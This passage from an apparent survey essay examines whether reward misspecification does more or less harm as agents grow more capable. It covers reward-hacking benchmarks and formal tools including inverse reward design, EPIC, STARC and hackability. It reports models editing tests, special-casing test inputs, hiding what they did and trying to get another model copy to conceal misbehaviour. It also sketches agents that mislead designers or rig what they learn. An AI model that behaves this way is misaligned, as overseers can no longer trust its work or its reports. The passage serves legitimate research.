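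If a paragraph of instructions can have this effect, so can a change in training, and every new model differs from the last in training as well as in capability. The closest to a controlled comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, a related model that went through heavy reinforcement learning. On the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6% of attempts and R1-Zero in 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such evaluations, treats this as suggestive evidence about training and does not infer a general effect of scale from differences between models. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the inclination to cheat, because reinforcement learning also changes what a model can do.

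The drop in cheating from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 has the same ambiguity, but it is hard to attribute to greater ability. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer SWE-Bench Pro tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13. If the newer model had stopped cheating because it could now solve the tasks, it would still have passed them. It is more likely that something in its training or test conditions prevented it from cheating in the same way.

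A cheating rate also does not measure how much the designer loses from a distorted reward. Cheating deprives the designer of working software only on tasks the model could have solved honestly, though on other tasks it still misleads anyone who relies on the result. METR's figure of 11.3 hours counts cheating on either kind of task as failure, so an equally able model trained never to cheat might score higher. To measure the loss, a developer would have to train models of several sizes by the same recipe, once with the flawed scoring system and once with a corrected one, and compare how much they solve honestly.

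### Whether trained systems pursue their reward

The discussion so far has assumed that a trained system maximises its reward more or less well. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, disputed this in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that in the usual training methods, reward is a signal that strengthens whatever computations in the network led to the rewarded behaviour. This does not guarantee that the finished network represents the reward or pursues it, just as people do not necessarily want the chemical signals that shaped their habits.

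Under the policy-gradient rule, for example, a reward for an output that the model never produces has no effect, however large it is. Suppose a proxy overvalues option B, but the agent tries only A and C during training and learns to take A. It may later become very good at getting A in new situations without the error about B ever causing harm. On Turner's view, making such a system more intelligent need not make it better at maximising the proxy, so the pessimist can't assume that it will eventually pursue every option the proxy overrates.

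One answer is that the distortion can do damage without any such desire. The network that stopped its car on the slip road did not need to know what average speed was or that anyone was measuring it. Training favoured parameters that scored well, and those parameters produced a stationary car. The curves of Gao and colleagues don't depend on assumptions about motives either. Turner's argument restricts only the inference from behaviour that training has reinforced to behaviour that it has never reinforced.

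A model that never tries an exploit is never rewarded for it, but greater capability also weakens this protection. A model that understands how its work is scored can think of an exploit in advance, try it once and have training reinforce it, whereas a weaker model would have to find it by chance. The objection fails for systems that do use their reward directly. A planner that compares plans by their predicted reward, like the foraging bird, will take an overrated option as soon as its search finds one, and so will best-of-n sampling.

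Recent reward hacking has intensified the dispute but not settled it. Models now read scoring code, search for hidden answers and sometimes hide what they did. METR reports that the incidents OpenAI shared with it included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. The models seem to be pursuing a goal, but it could be to pass the tests, which they can see, or to appear to have finished the job, rather than to get reward. Either goal would have gone along with high reward in training, and an evaluation usually has no reward to pursue.

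The way a model cheats may indicate whether training left it with particular habits or a general drive for high scores. A model with habits should repeat a few familiar tricks, while one with a general drive should use whatever trick is available. Zhong and colleagues sorted the cheating into four methods, such as editing the tests or making the program recognise a test and return the expected answer. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four in more than 14% of cases, while Claude models and the Chinese model Qwen3-Coder edited the tests more than 79% of the time, so the answer may differ between developers. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, a model's behaviour in one game was only weakly linked to its behaviour in another. This seems to suggest habits, although some of the planted flaws were harder to find than others, which could also explain the weak link.

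GPT-5's sensitivity to instructions is also open to both readings. A system that optimised only for passing the tests should ignore a request to stop and report them, while one that optimised for approval from whoever grades it might comply, because the stricter wording suggests a stricter grader.

In stronger models, habits should still stay close to the situations that produced them, and developers can remove them by repairing the training tasks. A model with a general drive for high scores would find new errors in the reward as it became more capable, much as the pessimist predicts for a perfect maximiser, and it could also learn to avoid being caught. METR says it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer visible faults, because they could have learned to evade detection. An auditor who finds no violations in GPT-6 Astra's passes on SWE-Bench Pro can't rule out such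 evasion from the records of those passes alone.

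## Agents that treat the reward as evidence of what was meant

A flawed reward might also do less harm when the agent is capable enough to work out what the designer meant. Anyone who watches the robot arm flip the red block over can see that its designer wanted the block stacked. A system that knows enough about people should be able to see this too. If it then acts on the intention instead of the reward, errors in the reward do little harm.

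This argument requires the agent both to infer the intention and to be motivated to act on it. Capability provides at most the ability to infer, so the designer has to build in the motivation. An agent that maximises its proxy can use a correct belief about the designer's intention to predict when the designer will object. The energy-grid agent could know exactly why the safety thresholds exist and still loosen them. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 presumably understood the tasks about equally well under loose and strict instructions, yet it cheated far less under the strict ones.

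### Inverse reward design

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose an agent that treats its reward function as an observation about what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She has only maps of grass and dirt in mind, but the robot later encounters lava.

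The agent starts from a model of how Alice chose the proxy. She is more likely to pick a proxy the better it works in the training environment:

probability of the proxy, given the true reward ∝ exp(β × expected true return of the behaviour it produces in training).

Here β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The agent then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying this probability by its prior probability for each possible true reward.

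Suppose Alice can choose between a proxy that sends the robot along a dirt path and one that sends it across a lawn, and β is 3. If the path is better by 1, she picks the first proxy 95% of the time, and if the lawn is better by 1, she picks it 5% of the time. An agent that started out thinking these two cases equally likely and received the first proxy is therefore 95% sure that the path is better. The map has no lava, so the robot would behave the same way whatever value she put on lava, and the agent's beliefs about lava don't change from its prior.

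The agent still has to decide how to act under this uncertainty. Suppose crossing the lava saves 2 points of travel, and the agent thinks lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. The average is 0, so an agent that maximises expected reward drives across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead make their agent cautious by having it sample possible true rewards and pick the route with the best worst-case result. Crossing might leave it 8 points worse off, so it goes round.

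Adding a constant to one candidate reward doesn't affect an agent that maximises expected reward, but it can change which candidate a cautious agent treats as the worst. The cautious agent therefore needs a common reference point for comparing candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three, and the average behaviour in training worked best, which they attribute to the similarity of their training and test maps.

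### The lava experiment

They tested the method on grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. They compared their agent with one that planned directly with the proxy, and counted how often each entered lava.

In the simplest version, the agents had a separate indicator for lava, and the proxy gave it an arbitrary value. A second version imitated reward hacking by using two sensors whose readings matched during training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target, so the literal agent could head for the lava as if it were the target. The inferring agent allowed for the possibility that Alice might have meant either sensor, so it went to the target that both sensors identified. In both versions, the inferring agent entered lava less often than the literal agent.

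The harder versions had no lava indicator, only 50 numbers describing each square. When Alice's proxy was a linear function of those numbers, fitted to 1,000 examples of safe terrain, the results were similar to those in the simple versions. When she first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse. The classifier could label lava as target before the agent reasoned about it.

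The experiment supports the method in small worlds where the agent's assumptions were close to the truth. Even there, caution makes the agent avoid a new terrain whether it is lava or a giant pot of gold. A more capable agent can reach more unfamiliar situations, including good ones, so it may give up more return by avoiding them all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer about such cases will be essential.

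### What takes the place of the distorted reward

Once the agent has a probability for each possible true reward, maximising expected reward means maximising the average of those rewards, weighted by their probabilities. That average is a new proxy. It depends on the agent's prior and its model of the designer, so an error in either distorts what the agent maximises, as an error in the reward function would.

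In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, an agent that takes scores literally prefers an option scoring 25 to one scoring 4. An agent that knows how the errors are distributed prefers the option scoring 4, because it expects a true value of about 1 from that option and only about 0.1 from the other, whose score is almost certainly an error. If this agent's beliefs are right, its expected true return can't fall as it searches more options, because extra options can't lower the best expected value available. The loss from distortion may still grow, since an agent with the true reward also gains from the wider search and may gain more.

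But if the agent wrongly believes that the errors are normally distributed, with mean 0 and the same spread as the true values, it halves every score. This leaves the order unchanged, so the agent picks the option scoring 25, as the literal agent does.

The model of the designer relies on several such assumptions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the proxies the designer could have chosen are known, along with how the agent responds to each in the training environment. The agent's response matters when the designer chose the reward to help a weak agent. In Sorg's fishing experiment, the best reward for a short-lived learner penalised fish, although the designer valued them most. A stronger agent that knew about the learner's short lifetime could recognise the penalty as a correction for it. If the stronger agent instead assumed that the reward was designed for a perfect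 planner, it would conclude that the designer dislikes fish.

### Goals and mistakes that fit the same behaviour

An agent could try to learn its model of the designer by watching people. Inverse reinforcement learning aims to do this by inferring a reward function from behaviour. To make the inference, the agent needs some idea of how people turn goals into actions, including the mistakes they make.

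Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a person's behaviour can't determine both their goals and their mistakes. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner that turns the reward into behaviour. Someone who pursues a goal fairly competently behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and a planner that reverses it. An observer that can predict every action in every situation still can't tell the two apart.

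Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because reversing both the reward and the planner adds only two minus signs. Other explanations are simpler than the sensible one, such as that the person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they do and so never makes a mistake. A realistic account is more complex because it has to include details such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

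Inverse reward design has the same ambiguity. Its formula multiplies β by the true return, so reversing the signs of both leaves every probability unchanged. Alice's proxy is equally good evidence for a competent designer who wants the robot to reach the target and for a perverse one who wants the opposite. The agent infers that she is competent only because its programmers assumed that β is positive.

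Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that methods that rely only on behaviour and simplicity will fail "no matter how powerful they become", but not that the problem is hopeless. People often agree about each other's goals and errors, so they must share assumptions that go beyond the behaviour they see. Designers could give an agent the same assumptions.

### Small errors in the model of a person

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) studies what an observer concludes from unlimited data when its model of the person is wrong. If the observer assumes that people always act optimally, any deviation from that model can lead it to a wrong conclusion. If it assumes the softmax rule, it still identifies the best policy as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation.

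People with systematic biases don't always meet that condition. Suppose someone would be better off saving a bonus but spends it 60% of the time. With β = 1, an observer using the softmax rule infers that spending is worth about 0.41 more to them than saving. Further observations make the observer more certain of this. An agent that gathers and processes more data is therefore no safer from this kind of error.

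Skalse and Abate also found that the observer must know the person's discount factor exactly to be sure of getting the best policy right. In later work, they proved that any error in the discount factor, however small, can leave the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. They had previously presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to a nearly correct reward.

Potential-based shaping cancels only at the discount factor used to construct it. Suppose a person discounts at 0.91 and doesn't care whether they are in room X or room Y, but the observer assumes they discount at 0.9. A reward of 0 everywhere fits the observer's data. A reward of 900 for entering Y, −100 for each further step there and −1,000 for leaving fits equally well, because at 0.9 the discounted rewards sum to zero whenever the person leaves. At 0.91, entering Y and staying there for ever is worth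 about −111. Multiplying the three rewards by a thousand would make that about −111,000 without affecting the fit.

An observer that prefers simple or small rewards would choose the zeros, so the theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't predict what usually happens. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward is still among them. They prove a similar result for an observer that is slightly wrong about the effects of actions. A wrong β doesn't distort the inferred ranking of policies if the rest of the softmax model is right.

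### Whether capability corrects these errors

Some of these errors concern ordinary facts, such as which maps Alice tested or how heavily people discount the future. A more capable agent should get these right more often, provided its programmers let it revise its beliefs about them. More computing power also improves the inference. Exact inverse reward design requires solving a planning problem for every proxy the designer might have chosen, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to approximate it.

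Evidence can also correct a poor prior, unless that prior rules out the true reward. If the agent gives the true reward a probability of 1% and each observation favours it by two to one, ten independent observations raise that probability to 91%. If the agent gives it a probability of zero, no amount of evidence can raise it. This could happen in the lava experiment if the agent saw terrain only as colour values and could consider only linear functions of them, since probably none of those functions would express what Alice wants.

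Capability helps least with deciding what counts as a mistake. A well-read agent could learn what people say about this, and probably predict their judgments better than they could themselves. But it would use those judgments to define its goal only if it were designed to. The judgments also vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, so someone has to decide which ones the agent should follow.

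### An agent that influences what it learns

So far the agent has inferred the reward first and acted afterwards. If it does both at once, its actions can affect what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent what career to pursue and treats the answer as final. The child would get a reward of 10 for becoming a banker under the banker reward function, and 1 for becoming a doctor under the doctor reward function.

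If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it asks the mother, and so chooses its goal instead of learning it. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the average reward function it expects to end up with.

A riggable process can make the agent do things that are bad by every standard it is considering. Suppose asking the mother takes 2 points off the child's reward. The child still asks her, because 8 points as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor. Yet asking the father would have scored higher under both the banker's reward function (10 against 8) and the doctor's (1 against −1).

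Better information can make a learning process riggable. If each parent is equally likely to favour either career, independently of the other parent, a child who knows nothing more expects a reward of 5.5 whichever parent it asks. A child who has overheard both parents' opinions can choose which one to ask. It can then get 10 whenever at least one parent favours banking, which raises its expected reward to 7.75. The learning rule is the same in both cases, but the better-informed child can exploit it.

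A process that isn't riggable may still allow manipulation. In another of their examples, a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can take an action that reverses which side it wants to win. Each goal still has a 50% chance, but the agent takes the action because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

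Armstrong and colleagues therefore propose a stricter condition. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not change. One way to meet this condition is to define the goal by what the parent would have answered without interference. A more capable agent should be better at estimating that answer, and it gains nothing by changing the parent's actual answer.

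This condition protects the learning process but doesn't ensure that the agent learns the right goal. A comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, gives the example of an agent that is certain from the start that its goal is to make its teacher smile. The process is uninfluenceable because nothing the agent does can change that goal, but the agent still has an incentive to drug the teacher.

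### Learning preferences during operation

Marklund and colleagues find that a fixed proxy needs an enormous amount of information to be safe, and they propose continual learning as a possible way to avoid this problem. The designer could correct the agent after seeing what it does, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and gather evidence of the designer's wishes from its surroundings.

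The simplified version of their proof suggests that the designer might need to supply far less information this way. Once the agent knows which of the billion groups is attainable, the designer could answer questions about that group instead of identifying safe outcomes in most of the groups in advance. The minimum information then drops from 2.3 billion bits to about 2.3. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, the agent would find a safe one after about a hundred yes-or-no questions on average, even if it could infer nothing about other outcomes from each answer. If only one in a trillion is safe, it would have to generalise from the answers.

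This benefit depends on the designer judging each proposed outcome correctly, and on the agent asking before it does something irreversible. The energy-grid agent could describe a plan's effect on outages without mentioning the loosened thresholds. If its goal were to do whatever the designer approves, it would have a reason to do this, because a misleading description might get an easier plan approved. Marklund and colleagues leave open when continual updating would prevent a catastrophe.

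## Formal ways to state the claim

The answer has so far depended on the kind of distortion, the kind of capability and the task. A precise version of the claim has to fix all three. The designer chooses a class of distortions, an ordering of agents by capability and a set of environments, and then claims that

L(c′) ≤ L(c) whenever c′ is at least as capable as c,

for every distortion in the class and every environment in the set.

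Changing any one of the three choices can change the answer. For example, suppose a softmax agent chooses among options A, B and C, worth 3, 2 and 0. If the proxy scores B at 2.9, the agent's loss tends to 0 as β grows, but if the proxy scores B at 3.1, the loss tends to 1. The answer therefore depends on the distortion. It also depends on how the agents are ordered. With B at 2.9, the softmax agent's loss rises before it falls as β grows, whereas an agent that always takes the highest-scoring option it has found loses nothing, however many options it finds.

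To see the effect of the environment, suppose the proxy swaps the values of B and C. As β rises from 1 to 4, the softmax agent's loss falls from 0.45 to 0.04 if all three options are available, but rises from 1.52 to 2.00 if A is unavailable. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, use a similar example to criticise the usual test of a learned reward, which is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, so the test doesn't reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to the option the user likes least.

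The inequality is also very demanding. If the capability scale starts with an agent that ignores its reward, distortion causes no loss at that point, so any harmful distortion further up the scale violates the inequality. A weaker version requires only that L(c) tends to zero as capability grows without limit, which allows the loss to rise first.

### Ways to order agents by capability

| Measure of capability | Weakest agent | What its choice depends on |
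|---|---|---|
| Planning depth | looks one step ahead | sizes of the rewards within its horizon |
| Softmax β, or a budget of divergence from a starting policy | acts at random or follows the starting policy | sizes of all the rewards |
| Number of options sampled | takes one option at random | order of the options it has drawn |
| Nested sets of policies | picks from the smallest set | order of the policies in its set |

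On the last measure, one agent is more capable than another if it can carry out every policy the other can, and some that the other can't. Each agent picks the policy in its set with the highest proxy return. Suppose three policies have true values of 1, 2 and −10, and proxy values of 1, 2 and 3.

| Policies available | True return with the proxy | True return with the true reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
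| First | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First and second | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All three | −10 | 2 | 12 |

Adding the second policy helps the designer, but adding the third lowers the true return from 2 to −10. The return rises before it falls because the harmful policy is added last. If that policy had been added first, the true return would have been −10 from the start. Pessimists usually assume that harmful policies are the hardest to find, and a chain of nested sets makes that assumption explicit.

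When an agent samples its options, the same assumption enters through the probability of drawing each policy. If the three policies are equally likely, the expected true return falls with every extra draw, from −2.33 with one draw to −4.78 with two. If the third has a probability of 0.001 and the other two are equally likely, the expected true return rises from 1.49 with one draw to 1.91 with six, then falls to −5.6 with 1,000. So when a measure starts from a particular policy or distribution, the answer depends on that starting point as well as on the reward.

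Nested sets leave many agents unranked. For example, an agent that can use only the first two policies is neither more nor less capable than one that can use only the first and third. With nested sets, every agent also chooses perfectly from its set, so they can represent limits on which policies an agent can use, but not its slips or misjudgments.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that two ways of restraining an agent, keeping it close to a starting policy and stopping its training early, can both be seen as limiting how much it learns about its environment. The information an agent has about its environment would then be another measure of its capability.

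### Which distortions change nothing at all

The claim could also mean that the class of distortions that leave an agent's behaviour unchanged grows with capability. For the softmax agent in the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, that class is the same at β = 0.1 as at β = 1,000. Only a perfect optimiser behaves the same under every distortion that preserves the best policies.

So improving a softmax agent makes no additional distortions exactly harmless until the agent is perfect. Before then, improvement changes only the size of the loss, and bounding the loss requires a measure of the distortion's size.

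### Measuring the distance between two rewards

The average gap between proxy and true reward is a poor measure of distortion because it counts harmless changes, such as doubling every reward, and can miss serious ones. For example, a reward multiplied by 0.001 is very close to the same reward multiplied by −0.001, but the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, that avoids both problems. It first puts each reward into a standard form that removes potential-based shaping. The reward for moving from s to s′ by action a becomes

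R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action. If a designer had raised the potential of s, the reward for leaving s would be lower, but so would the average reward for leaving s. The formula subtracts that average, so the potential cancels. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen "coverage distribution" of moves. The distance is

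√((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Since correlation ignores scale, doubling a reward has no effect.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a perfect optimiser of the proxy loses at most

16K × (size of the true reward) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ).

Here K measures how well the coverage distribution represents what optimal agents do. No move may be more than K times as likely under either reward's optimal policy as under the coverage distribution. The bound is loose. Suppose γ = 0.9, K = 10, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the size of the true reward is 0.5. Returns then span a range of 20, so the bound is informative only if the distance is below 0.025, which requires a correlation above 0.998.

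The bound holds even in environments with different dynamics, as long as K covers them. EPIC achieves this by counting moves that are impossible in the training environment, because they may become possible later. But counting those moves can hide a serious error. Suppose the true reward is X + r and the proxy is X − r, where X rewards only impossible moves, such as walking through walls, and r rewards only possible ones. If X is uncorrelated with r in standard form and has 100 times its standard deviation, the EPIC distance is only 0.01. In the actual environment X is always zero, which leaves r as the true reward and −r as the proxy, so the proxy ranks every pair of policies the wrong way round.

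### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances for a single environment. (The name stands for Standardised Reward Comparison.) Each has three steps:

- Canonicalise: replace each reward with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by potential-based shaping or S′-redistribution.
- Normalise: divide the result by its size, so that scale doesn't matter.
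- Compare: measure the distance between the two results.

One way to canonicalise a reward function is to fix a policy, such as acting at random, and replace the reward for each action with the advantage of taking that action once and then following the policy. For options worth 3, 2 and 0, choosing at random earns 1.67 on average, so the advantages are 1.33, 0.33 and −1.67.

The table shows the results of this method for the three-option example, using Euclidean distance halved so that it runs from 0 to 1. The third column gives the worst misranking, which is the largest loss of true return an agent could incur by switching to a policy that scores at least as high on the proxy. Policies may choose randomly between options.

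| Proxy | STARC distance | Worst misranking | Loss of a perfect optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| B at 2.9 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0 |
| B at 3.1 | 0.18 | 1.06 | 1 |
| B and C swapped | 0.65 | 2.67 | 0 |
| All signs reversed | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The distance closely tracks the worst misranking but is a poor measure of the perfect optimiser's loss. For example, if the proxy values B at 2.9, it is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with a probability of 0.967 and C otherwise. The gamble's true value is 2.9, while B's is only 2. A perfect optimiser takes A and never faces this choice, but an agent that can't get A for certain might face it.

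Skalse and colleagues prove that this relationship holds in general. If the proxy rates policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then switching from π₁ to π₂ costs at most

U × (range of true returns) × (STARC distance),

where the constant U depends on the environment and the version of STARC but not on the rewards. They also prove a matching lower bound. There is always some pair of policies for which the cost is at least a smaller constant times the same product. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for every misranking to be small. EPIC has no upper bound of this form in any environment, because its bound depends on the size of the true reward, which can be much larger than the range of returns.

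The lower bound is possible only because STARC concerns one environment. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance could guarantee a minimum loss in every environment. In an environment where the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same, so no distortion can do harm.

In randomly generated environments with 32 states, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation between distance and the regret of optimal policies was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for STARC using the same measures of size and distance. Estimating STARC from samples is less reliable. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimates still ranked the five rewards in the expected order.

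STARC gives an upper bound on the loss but doesn't show how the loss changes with capability. The bound holds at any level of capability, provided the agent scores at least as well on the proxy as an equally capable agent that has the true reward. Agents that pick the best policy from a fixed set meet this condition, but softmax agents may not. If the proxy is a tenth of the true reward, the STARC distance is zero, but a softmax agent with β = 4 still loses 0.78 in the three-option example. A planner with a short horizon may also fail the condition, because shaping can mislead it even though STARC treats shaping as no change.

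### Hackable rewards

A stricter approach is to check whether the proxy misranks any pair of policies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from some policy to another increases proxy return but decreases true return. This definition doesn't assume that the agent finds the best policy, or predict what path its training will take.

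Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, earning a reward for each room it cleans.

| True rewards | Proxy rewards | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | no |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | yes |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | no |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | yes |

In the second row, the proxy ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. In the last row, it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, which has a true value of 2.5, above cleaning only the kitchen, which has a true value of 3. Leaving out details is safe as long as their combined value is less than that of any single detail kept.

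A hackable proxy can hurt a less capable agent without hurting a very capable one. With the rewards in the last row, a robot that can clean all three rooms does so under either reward and loses nothing. If its battery lasts only long enough to clean either the attic and bedroom or the kitchen, it makes the wrong choice under the proxy and loses 0.5.

If the agent breaks ties in the designer's favour, then on this measure the claim holds for every chain of nested policy sets exactly when the pair of rewards is unhackable. When the proxy misranks two policies, an agent that has only the truly better one has zero loss. Adding the other policy makes the agent switch to it, and its loss rises. When the proxy misranks no pair, the loss is zero for every set.

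A proxy is almost never unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any policy, including those that choose at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. For example, the proxy in the first row of the table is unhackable only if the robot can't choose at random. Compare cleaning just the kitchen with a gamble that cleans the whole house with probability 1/6 and otherwise cleans nothing. The expected true reward is higher for the kitchen (1 against 0.5), but the expected proxy reward is higher for the gamble (0.33 against 0).

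The general argument for policies that can depend on the past is similar. Suppose two unhackable rewards share a best policy and a worst one. Any other policy then has the same true return as some gamble between the best and the worst, and the same proxy return as another such gamble. If the two gambles had different odds, a gamble with odds in between would be better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other, which unhackability rules out. So the odds match for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies alike. A different proof covers policies that depend only on the current state.

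The theorem still applies if we consider only policies whose return is within some margin of the best, however small, or only policies that are almost deterministic. It fails for finite sets of policies, as long as at least two of them behave differently. If we gradually change the true reward until it reverses the ranking of some pair of policies, we must pass a point where the first pair is tied and no pair has yet reversed. The reward at that point is unhackable but not equivalent to the true one.

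Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It counts misrankings that are tiny or that no training run would encounter. It also treats the proxy and true rewards symmetrically, so a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable partly because it gives no credit for solving climate change. That omission is unlikely to cause trouble while the robot learns to wash dishes.

### Proxies that are accurate on familiar behaviour

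Developers usually check a learned reward on a set of test data. Skalse and colleagues warn in *STARC* that a good result guarantees accuracy only on similar data, while optimisation moves the agent towards behaviour the data doesn't cover. Suppose a proxy is exact for 9,999 of 10,000 equally common options but gives the last one 10 when it is truly worth 0. The average error is only 0.001, but if the best option is worth 3, a perfect optimiser of the proxy picks the last option and gets 0 instead of 3.

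Low average error does limit the loss if the agent's behaviour stays close enough to the data. Let ε be the average error, and suppose that neither the agent nor the best policy visits any combination of state and action more than K times as often as the data do. The average error each of them meets is then at most Kε, so

loss ≤ 2Kε/(1 − γ).

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an error of 0.001 lowers the return by at most 2% of its range when K = 10. When K = 1,000, the bound excludes no possible loss. A more capable agent can seek out rarer situations, which raises K, so the same test result provides a weaker guarantee as the agent improves.

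Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build this dependence on familiar behaviour into their definition of a proxy. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The proxy may be wrong by any amount elsewhere. They define reward hacking as optimising a proxy and getting a lower true return than the base policy.

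In a traffic task like the one Pan and colleagues used, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes as long as people drive normally. When Laidlaw and colleagues optimised average speed, the correlation broke down and the true return fell below that of the base policy. They found the same pattern in simulations of an epidemic and of insulin treatment, and in training a language model on human feedback.

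To prevent this, they penalise the agent for departing from the base policy. A short calculation shows why such a penalty can work. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus an error that is uncorrelated with it. If the new policy raises the proxy return by g, the error can account for at most √((1 − r²)χ²) of that gain, so

gain in true return ≥ [g − √((1 − r²)χ²)]/r.

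The χ² divergence measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. It is the average, under the base policy, of (new frequency / base frequency − 1)². With r = 0.8 and g = 1, the formula guarantees that the true return rises by at least 0.19 if χ² is 2, but guarantees no improvement if χ² is 4. A better proxy allows more optimisation, since with r = 0.95 the guaranteed rise is 0.40 even when χ² is 4.

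Developers of language models usually penalise a different quantity, the KL divergence between the two policies' choices of action. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend changing this in two ways. Comparing visits instead of actions takes account of where the actions lead, since a driver who steers very slightly to one side at every moment soon ends up somewhere new. And χ² punishes rare extremes much more heavily than KL does. For example, the policy that produced enormous proxy rewards once in 10,000 attempts had a KL divergence of only about 0.002, but its χ² divergence is about 10,000. (That reward has infinite variance, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it, but a χ² penalty would still deter the policy.)

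In every environment tested, penalising differences in visits gave a higher true return than penalising differences in actions. The χ² version was less sensitive to the penalty's strength than the KL version and often did better.

### The claim for particular agents and distortions

These frameworks cover different agents. The original EPIC bound covers only perfect optimisers, but Skalse and colleagues extend it to any pair of policies. STARC and hackability also cover bounded agents, provided the agents' limits restrict which policies they can choose and not how they compare them. The correlation guarantee covers agents that stay near a base policy and does not extend to perfect optimisers. The depth bound for shaped rewards is still the relevant result for planners with a short horizon.

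The table applies both versions of the claim to five combinations. Each entry in the third and fourth columns covers every distortion of the stated kind, so a single counterexample makes it false.

| Distortion | Capability | L never rises | L tends to zero | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the order of options with certain outcomes | Nested sets of options | true | true | the agent picks the same option under either reward |
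| Keeps the order of options with certain outcomes | Softmax β | false | true | with B at 2.9, the loss peaks near β = 4, but the best option eventually dominates |
| Potential-based shaping with a bounded potential | Planning depth, with an accurate model and γ below 1 | false | true | the faulty potential in the corridor raises the loss at depth 3, but the depth bound shrinks to zero |
| Correlated with the true reward under a base policy | Budget of divergence from that policy | false | false | Laidlaw and colleagues found that full optimisation can do worse than the base policy |
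| Errors of a learned reward model | Size of the language model that optimises it | unproved | unproved | Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes and did not measure L |
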